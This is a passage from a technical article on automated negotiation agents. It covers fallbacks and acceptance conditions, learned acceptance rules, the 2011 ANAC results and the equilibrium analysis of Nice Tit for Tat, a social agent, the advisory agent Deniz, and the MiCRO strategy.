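A fallback has the opposite effect, as the last column of the table shows. A fallback of 0.6 doubles the threshold when A expects one more offer, but makes almost no difference when it expects 100. If A has a fallback, AC_combi also needs to check B's offer against it, because the formula compares the offer only with other offers. With a fallback of 0.4, A would still accept an offer of 1/3 near the deadline and get less than its fallback. The experiment didn't need this check because the fallback was always 0.

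If the fallback also loses value over time, A has a third option, leaving early. If A has a fallback of 0.4 and expects B to stay at 1/3, it should end the talks at once. Baarslag and colleagues expected such settings to require new acceptance conditions that compare continuing, accepting and walking away.

A fallback also affects what an agent should offer. In an example from Florijn and colleagues, Bo has time for one dinner proposal to a friend, Ace:

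| Proposal | Value to Bo | Chance that Ace accepts | Expected value, no fallback | Expected value, fallback of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Without a fallback, Bo should propose fast food. If there is a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, Bo loses less from a refusal and should take a chance on sushi.

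Florijn and colleagues give an algorithm for planning several proposals. It starts with the fallback and repeatedly adds the proposal that raises the expected value most, keeping the list in descending order of value to the agent. They prove that this gives the best sequence if each proposal's chance of acceptance doesn't change during the negotiation. With two proposals and no fallback, Bo should suggest sushi and then fast food, for an expected value of 0.40. With the fallback, Bo should concede less after a refusal and suggest Italian second, for an expected value of 0.44.

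The same comparison applies to A in the stall. Suppose there is time for only one more offer. A can accept 1/3 or propose high price with fast delivery. With no fallback, proposing is better if B's chance of accepting is above 1/2. With a fallback worth 0.2, proposing is better if that chance is above 2/7, or about 29%.

That chance may depend on how A has behaved. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as negotiators, includes simulated opponents that never accept a price beyond their limit. Within that limit, their probability of accepting depends partly on the time left and on the other side's recent concessions. A fast concession makes some more likely to accept and others less likely. A sudden move to the Nash point could therefore make an opponent less likely to accept if it expects further concessions to follow.

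### Rules that agents learn

Razeghi, Yavuz and Aydoğan (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning for acceptance strategy in bilateral negotiations*, trained a neural network to accept or reject offers. Its inputs were the value of the current offer, the margin over the fallback, the time, the value of the agent's own next offer and a fixed target of 0.8. The final reward was twice the difference between the final utility and the target, so a deal worth 0.6 gave a reward of −0.4 and a breakdown gave −1.6.

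The agent trained for 1,200 negotiations in the England–Zimbabwe domain against Gahboninho, which concedes only near the deadline. It learned to reject early offers and wait. In tests, it did better than AC_next in some cases and about the same in others. This is a modest result, since AC_combi had already beaten AC_next without any training.

Learned behaviour also may not carry over to new opponents. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a single network that learned the whole strategy. When its set of opponents grew to include agents from the 2022 competition, the network did much worse against all of them, including the simpler ones it had previously beaten.

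*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence for a learned acceptance rule. In its tournament, programs representing shippers and carriers bargained over freight prices, with at most six turns each. A matching procedure then decided which of the agreed deals went ahead. Two of the nine programs, ML and ML2, used the same learned model to choose offers. ML used a formula to decide whether to accept, while ML2 used a second model trained to predict whether to accept.

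ML's formula compares the value of the current offer with an estimate of the value of continuing. The estimate is the average of the current offer and the agent's own last offer, multiplied by the square root of the share of time left. The formula also adjusts for other negotiations in progress. In the stalled example, the average of 1/3 and 5/6 is 7/12. Without the adjustment, A would accept 1/3 with about 33% of the time left, much earlier than under AC_combi.

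De Avila-Armenta and colleagues first had ML compare the current offer with the one it was about to make, but found that it accepted far too early. For example, if A was about to concede to 2/3, the average would fall to 1/2, and A would accept 1/3 with 44% of the time left instead of making an offer that could have got it twice as much. AC_next's advantage over AC_prev therefore doesn't extend to every rule that uses the upcoming offer.

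The learned rule made carriers more selective. With equal numbers of shippers and carriers, ML2 matched in 79% of negotiations and earned an average margin of $98.50, counting failures as zero. ML matched in 89% but earned only $46.40. When shippers were scarce, ML2's advantage nearly vanished because its match rate fell to 62%. It earned $65.10, compared with $59.90 for ML. When the two programs represented shippers in the balanced market, ML2 earned slightly less than ML.

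Another program, RL, used isolated negotiations without competing carriers to learn how much to demand, and it accepted any offer that met that demand. In the balanced market, it found a match 62% of the time and earned $90.40. When shippers were scarce, it found a match only 16% of the time and earned $40.80. Its average margin per match rose from about $146 to $255, but that didn't make up for the deals it lost.

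Training can pass through a similar phase. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model learned to bargain as a buyer and was rewarded for lower prices. It soon began opening with offers so low that the seller kept walking away. Between the 12th and 20th rounds of training, its share of successful deals fell to the lowest point of the run.

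## How reciprocating agents fare against other strategies

Nice Tit for Tat came seventh out of eight in the final of the 2011 competition, with an average score of 0.678. The winner, HardHeaded, scored 0.749. HardHeaded lowers its demands on a fixed schedule rather than in response to its opponent's concessions. It concedes little until late and uses a frequency model only to choose among offers that it values about equally.

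### The 2011 results

Eighteen teams each submitted an agent and a negotiation scenario. In the qualifying round, every agent negotiated with every other agent in all 18 scenarios, and the eight with the highest average utility reached the final. Nice Tit for Tat was seventh in that round too. The finalists then had two weeks to improve their programs. The final used eight scenarios, each with between 3 and 390,625 possible outcomes. Baarslag and colleagues later ran the final 30 times to get more reliable averages and found no statistically significant difference between the agents in fourth to seventh place.

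The published scores also show how well each agent's opponents did and how the results varied with discounting, which reduced the value of late deals in four of the eight scenarios.

| Agent | Final score | Average score of its opponents | Score with discounting | Score without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Gahboninho | 0.740 | 0.647 | 0.704 | 0.776 |
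| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 0.842 | 0.751 | 0.622 |
| AgentK2 | 0.681 | 0.703 | 0.722 | 0.640 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.640 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.650 |
| Nice Tit for Tat | 0.678 | 0.694 | 0.742 | 0.615 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 0.635 | 0.738 | 0.496 |

HardHeaded's lead over Nice Tit for Tat came entirely from the scenarios without discounting, where Nice Tit for Tat came seventh. In the discounted scenarios, where delay reduced payoffs, Nice Tit for Tat scored slightly more than HardHeaded and came second to IAMhaggler2011, which predicts the opponent's concessions and plans its own around them.

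Discounting may not be the only reason. Two of the undiscounted scenarios, Energy and Nice or Die, also had the strongest conflict between the parties' preferences. But the other two, a trip to Amsterdam and the car sale, had deals that were good for both sides, and Nice Tit for Tat scored lowest of the eight finalists in each.

### Did the agent match its opponents?

In their short paper on the strategy, Baarslag and colleagues write that Nice Tit for Tat was the only agent in the tournament to match its opponent's behaviour, being tough with tough opponents and generous with generous ones. They suggest that it missed the top ranks because it didn't exploit generous opponents enough.

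The cited evidence concerns a different program, Simple Nice Tit for Tat, which is a variant of the relative tit for tat tactic. In *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011) tested it along with five other simple strategies and the seven agents from the 2010 competition. Each faced two opponents: Conceder Linear, which lowers its demands steadily until the deadline, and Hardliner, which repeats its favourite offer throughout.

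They measured how far an agent gave way by its concession rate:

CR = (1 − m) / (1 − F)

Here m is the lowest utility the agent proposed for itself, and F is its utility at the opponent's favourite outcome. The rate is 0 if the agent never concedes and 1 if it proposes an outcome worth F or less to itself. In the running example, F is 0 for A. A's rate is 1/6 if its lowest offer is high price with medium delivery, and 1/3 if it concedes as far as the Nash point.

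| Agent | Test | Concession rate against Conceder Linear | Concession rate against Hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Nice Tit for Tat | 2010 agents, two domains | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Nice Tit for Tat | 2011 finalists, eight scenarios | 0.169 | 0.876 |
| HardHeaded | 2011 finalists, eight scenarios | 0.041 | 0.622 |
| Gahboninho | 2011 finalists, eight scenarios | 0.219 | 0.907 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 2011 finalists, eight scenarios | 0.419 | 0.987 |

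Simple Nice Tit for Tat was the only agent in its test to match its opponents' concessions. The 2011 finalist conceded little to the generous opponent and almost everything to the stubborn one. Baarslag's thesis reports both tests and labels only Simple Nice Tit for Tat a "matcher".

The low rate against Conceder Linear fits the design of Nice Tit for Tat, since a reciprocating agent with a floor at its Nash utility never has to concede much. The high rate against Hardliner does not fit, because Hardliner makes no progress towards the Nash point, so under the reciprocal rule the agent should not concede either. Time-pressure adjustments could still have made it concede, but only as far as its floor.

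An agent that stopped at its true Nash utility could not have reached an average concession rate of 0.876. The opponent's favourite outcome gives the opponent a utility of 1, so the product of the two utilities there equals the agent's own utility, which can't exceed the product at the Nash point. Therefore, averaged over the two roles in a scenario, the concession rate at the Nash point is at most 1/(1 + g), where g is the square root of the product of the two Nash utilities. This limit is below 0.6 in seven of the eight scenarios. Even if the agent had conceded everything in the eighth, Nice or Die, its average rate would have been about 0.6.

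Nice Tit for Tat therefore made offers below its true Nash utility. It may have misestimated the Nash point, since it couldn't infer Hardliner's weights from one repeated offer. It may also have had a rule for the last moments that the published descriptions leave out. The concession rates are consistent with both explanations.

### Why it finished seventh

The exploitation objection has some support. Among the agents in the 2011 test, those that conceded less to Conceder Linear generally got more utility from it, and differences in concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in utility. HardHeaded conceded less to it than any other finalist.

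The scores from individual pairings are consistent with this. About 40% of HardHeaded's lead over Nice Tit for Tat came from matches against IAMhaggler2011 and TheNegotiator, the two finalists that conceded most to Hardliner. HardHeaded scored 0.913 against IAMhaggler2011 and 0.783 against TheNegotiator, while Nice Tit for Tat scored 0.836 and 0.662. Another quarter of the lead came from matches between HardHeaded and Nice Tit for Tat, in which they averaged 0.764 and 0.642 respectively.

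But generosity to conceding opponents can't fully explain Nice Tit for Tat's ranking, because Gahboninho and IAMhaggler2011 both ranked higher despite conceding more to Conceder Linear than it did.

The Nash point was a high enough target. If two agents had agreed on the true Nash point at the start of every negotiation, each would have averaged at least 0.82 across the eight scenarios and both roles, well above HardHeaded's 0.749. The 0.82 minimum follows from how close each scenario's best deal comes to giving both sides a utility of 1. The difficulty was reaching the target. In the car sale, the Nash point is worth at least 0.87 to each side, but Nice Tit for Tat averaged only 0.786. Getting 0.87 there would have raised its overall score by about 0.01, enough for third place if the other scores had stayed the same.

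Several parts of the program could have caused this shortfall. A poor opponent model would put the target in the wrong place, and the agent's late acceptance rule allows deals worth less than its Nash utility. Negotiations that ended without a deal would also lower the average. To separate these causes, researchers would have to rerun the final with the agent given its opponents' real preferences, and then with a different acceptance rule.

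Ranking agents by their own utility also favours HardHeaded, but this explains little of Nice Tit for Tat's low position. The combined utility of HardHeaded and its opponents averaged 1.36, compared with 1.37 for Nice Tit for Tat and its opponents. Ranking the finalists by combined utility would put IAMhaggler2011 first with 1.53 and HardHeaded sixth. Nice Tit for Tat would rise only to fifth, which is disappointing for an agent that aims for deals good for both sides.

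Nice Tit for Tat also did poorly against itself. Two copies averaged 0.634 each, compared with 0.776 for two copies of IAMhaggler2011. This is consistent with the stalls described earlier, although averages alone can't confirm that they happened.

Reciprocity may partly explain Nice Tit for Tat's weak results. An agent can get a deal with Hardliner only by giving in fully, so Nice Tit for Tat would have scored 0 if it had followed the reciprocal rule to the end. Its weak results against itself also suggest a problem with the rule, because two agents that concede only in response to each other's concessions may make no progress.

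### Which strategies survive when agents can switch

A tournament ranking depends on who enters, so Baarslag and colleagues used empirical game theory, which treats the tested strategies as options that players can choose between. They calculated the scores in all 6,435 possible groups of eight players, each using one of the eight finalist strategies with repeats allowed, and checked whether any player could do significantly better by switching.

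A group is an equilibrium if no player has a reason to switch strategies. In other cases, the players' best switches lead through a repeating cycle of groups. The share of starting groups that end up in each equilibrium or cycle gives some idea of how robust it is.

| Setting | Stable set | Share of starting groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, all eight strategies | A cycle involving Gahboninho, Nice Tit for Tat and AgentK2 | 100% |
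| Eight players, top three strategies | Eight Gahboninho | 92% |
| Eight players, top three strategies | Six HardHeaded, two IAMhaggler2011 | 8% |
| Eight players, all eight strategies | Seven Gahboninho, one Nice Tit for Tat | 37% |
| Eight players, all eight strategies | A cycle in which HardHeaded scores highest | 63% |
| Energy scenario only | Seven Gahboninho, one HardHeaded | 100% |
| Grocery scenario only | Eight IAMhaggler2011 | 54% |
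| Grocery scenario only | A cycle of tougher strategies | 46% |

The two-player cycle arises because Nice Tit for Tat is the best reply to Gahboninho, AgentK2 is the best reply to Nice Tit for Tat, and Gahboninho is the best reply to AgentK2. Gahboninho begins with small concessions to test whether its opponent adapts, and becomes tougher if the opponent keeps conceding. Neither agent gained much of an advantage when Gahboninho met Nice Tit for Tat, with Gahboninho averaging 0.728 and Nice Tit for Tat 0.716.

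Nice Tit for Tat is also part of an equilibrium in the full analysis, but only one player in the group uses it. That player gets 0.716, barely more than the 0.713 it would get by switching to Gahboninho. If a second player adopted Nice Tit for Tat, the two would do badly against each other, so the second player's score would fall from about 0.715 to 0.704.

A group of only Nice Tit for Tat agents is unstable because each scores 0.634, while a single player that switched to AgentK2 would score 0.793. Agents in ANAC can't remember earlier negotiations, so the others couldn't punish that player later.

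### An agent that combines several strategies

Sanchez-Anguix, Tunalı and colleagues (2021), in *Can Social Agents Efficiently Perform in Automated Negotiation?*, designed an agent for settings where parties may deal with each other again or share opinions about one another. Their social agent tries to get a good deal for both sides. It changes its behaviour according to the time left and how much the opponent has revealed:

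1. It explores different offers at first and accepts nothing.
2. It then keeps exploring, but accepts any offer that meets its target utility.
3. Once the opponent has proposed a large enough share of the possible outcomes, it uses a frequency model to look for the Nash point.
4. If the opponent hasn't revealed enough as the deadline approaches, it looks for offers that resemble the opponent's best offer so far.
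5. In the last moments, it offers the opponent's best offer back, or accepts any offer at least as good.

The agent measures concessions by comparing blocks of offers, because a single offer may be a mistake or a random test. It takes the 20% of offers in the latest block that are worth most to it, finds their median value, and compares this with the highest such median from earlier blocks. If the new median is higher, the agent lowers its target by the difference, up to a maximum step.

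That maximum makes the rule sensitive to how quickly the opponent concedes. Suppose the median value of B's best offers to A rises from 0 to 1/3 between two blocks, and A's maximum step is 0.05. A then lowers its target by only 0.05. If B stays at 1/3, A sees no further concession, so it never reciprocates the rest. B would have got more in return by making the same concession gradually.

As printed, the formula also lets the agent retaliate. If B's best offers get worse, A's target rises by the full difference, because the step limit applies only to A's concessions. It rises again after every block until B returns to its earlier level or the target reaches 1. In the same situation, Nice Tit for Tat would hold its position and wait.

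When the social agent trusts its model, it uses the Nash point differently from Nice Tit for Tat. It offers the outcome with the largest estimated product among those worth at least its current target. If A's target is 0.8, A offers high price with medium delivery. At any target of 2/3 or below, A offers high price with fast delivery, because no outcome has a larger product. In this phase, the agent therefore never offers an outcome worth less to it than the Nash point, even though the formula for its target doesn't include that point.

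Waiting until the opponent has made many different offers also protects the agent from some errors of Bayesian updating. If B repeats mid price with fast delivery, A never concludes that it knows B's weights. But B can still exploit the last-minute rule. In the half-way stall, A would eventually accept or propose mid price with fast delivery, which gives A 1/3 and B 5/6.

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues report that the agent did best on measures such as distance from the Nash point. Choosing it was also an equilibrium strategy in some of the groups of agents they studied, which supports the idea that a selfish designer could sometimes have reason to choose a social agent. The agent combines so many behaviours that its success doesn't show how much the estimated Nash point contributed.

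### An agent for advising people

The 2011 competitors could exchange thousands of offers, whereas people usually make only a few. Jonker and Aydoğan (2021) designed the agent Deniz for the Pocket Negotiator, a program that advises people during a negotiation. Experts told them to expect about three rounds in the United States and about 20 in North Africa, so Deniz needs a strategy that works with little data.

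Deniz sets the size of its concessions using a schedule based on the expected number of rounds, but the opponent's recent moves determine whether it concedes. It classifies those moves into the six kinds from the earlier section on copying concessions, and counts selfish and unfortunate moves as uncooperative and all others as cooperative.

If the opponent makes a selfish move after a cooperative one, Deniz repeats its last offer. It concedes after a second uncooperative move in a row if that move is selfish, but repeats its offer again after a third. After an unfortunate move, it may look for an efficient offer that is worth about as much to the opponent as the opponent's own offer. In other cases, it concedes.

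The printed rules treat a repeated offer as cooperative, so a stubborn opponent can get concessions without making any. But Jonker and Aydoğan write that Deniz repeated its own offers more often when people repeated theirs, so the program may differ from the printed rules. In their test of Deniz against HardHeaded, the agents reached no agreement.

The other tests used a job negotiation with 540 possible outcomes. At the Nash point, the employer gets 0.58 and the employee 0.70. Deniz played the employer in all four of these negotiations.

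| Employee's behaviour | Deniz's utility | Employee's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always conceded | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Started near the Nash point and waited | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Made varied offers, some inefficient | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Followed Deniz's advice | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Deniz got more than its Nash utility against an employee who aimed for a fair deal, and slightly less against an erratic one, even though it knew the employee's real utilities. Because it knew them, these results don't test how it would cope with a poor model of the employee. Jonker and Aydoğan also played the employee, and ran only one negotiation of each kind.

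Deniz also negotiated against 78 students. Without support, the students averaged 0.50 and Deniz 0.69. With the Pocket Negotiator's help, they averaged 0.53 and Deniz 0.68. The program could recommend offers using Deniz's own strategy, but students asked for advice only 2.3 times on average, and 29 never asked. Without support, the two sides' combined average was 1.19, compared with 1.28 at the Nash point. Deniz got a large share for itself, but the deals left some value unused. Most students found Deniz competitive.

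### Reciprocating without a Nash estimate

Dave de Jonge's MiCRO strategy more directly challenges the need for an estimated Nash point. The agent ranks every outcome by its own utility and proposes its favourite first. Each time the opponent makes a new offer, MiCRO proposes the next outcome on its list. If the opponent repeats an offer, MiCRO repeats one of its own. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for it as the next outcome on its list.

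Suppose A and B both use MiCRO in the running example. A opens with high price and late delivery, and B with low price and fast delivery. A then offers high price with medium delivery, and B offers mid price with fast delivery. Nice Tit for Tat could get stuck here, but each MiCRO agent has received a new offer, so it makes another new offer in return.

A's next two outcomes, high price with fast delivery and mid price with late delivery, are both worth 2/3 to it. If A proposes the first, B accepts. If A proposes the second, B rejects it and proposes either high price with fast delivery, which A accepts, or low price with medium delivery. If B proposes low price with medium delivery, A replies with high price and fast delivery, and B accepts. However they break ties, they reach the Nash point without knowing anything about each other's preferences.

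MiCRO also handles B's failed concession well. B's offer of low price with medium delivery is worse for A than B's previous offer, but it is new, so A replies with a new offer of its own. A doesn't have to decide whether B was trying to be generous or selfish, and it doesn't need to compare utilities because it uses only the order of its own preferences.

Because of the same feature, MiCRO doesn't always lead to the Nash point. Suppose again that a regulation requires the high price, leaving only the three delivery options. A opens with its favorite, late delivery, and B with its favorite, fast delivery. Medium delivery is next on both lists, so they agree on it. A gets 5/6 and B gets 1/3, whereas fast delivery, the Nash point, would give each 2/3. MiCRO doesn't account for how much more B loses than A gains when they settle on medium instead of fast delivery.

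MiCRO also has to offer the outcomes on its list one at a time. In the Energy scenario, 3,000 offers would cover less than 1% of the possible outcomes, so two MiCRO agents could run out of time long before their offers converged. If the opponent keeps repeating one offer, MiCRO stops conceding, which protects it from exploitation but can leave both sides without a deal. An estimated Nash point is therefore most useful when the domain is too large to work through or when the order of outcomes is a poor guide to a balanced deal.

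### Nice Tit for Tat as a test opponent

Researchers can use Nice Tit for Tat, the 2011 agent, to see how a new strategy performs against an opponent that estimates preferences and reciprocates. In the 2011 final, AgentK2 got the highest average score against it, 0.793, followed by HardHeaded with 0.764. Such scores are hard to interpret because a new agent might do well by finding good trade-offs or simply by waiting for Nice Tit for Tat to concede. The opponent's score and the distance from the Nash point would help distinguish the two.

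Recent competitions don't necessarily reward deals near the Nash point either. Under the scoring rules of ANAC's 2026 league, described earlier, an agent could learn the other side's preferences and use them to take more for itself.

Researchers also need to specify which tit-for-tat program they used. NegMAS includes a naive version that doesn't need an opponent model, and the same part of the library uses a component called ZeroSumModel. In the running example, an agent that assumed a zero-sum negotiation would estimate B's utility as 1 minus its own, and so expect the Nash point to be mid price with medium delivery. A strategy that does well against this agent might do much worse against one that looks for deals worth 2/3 to both sides.
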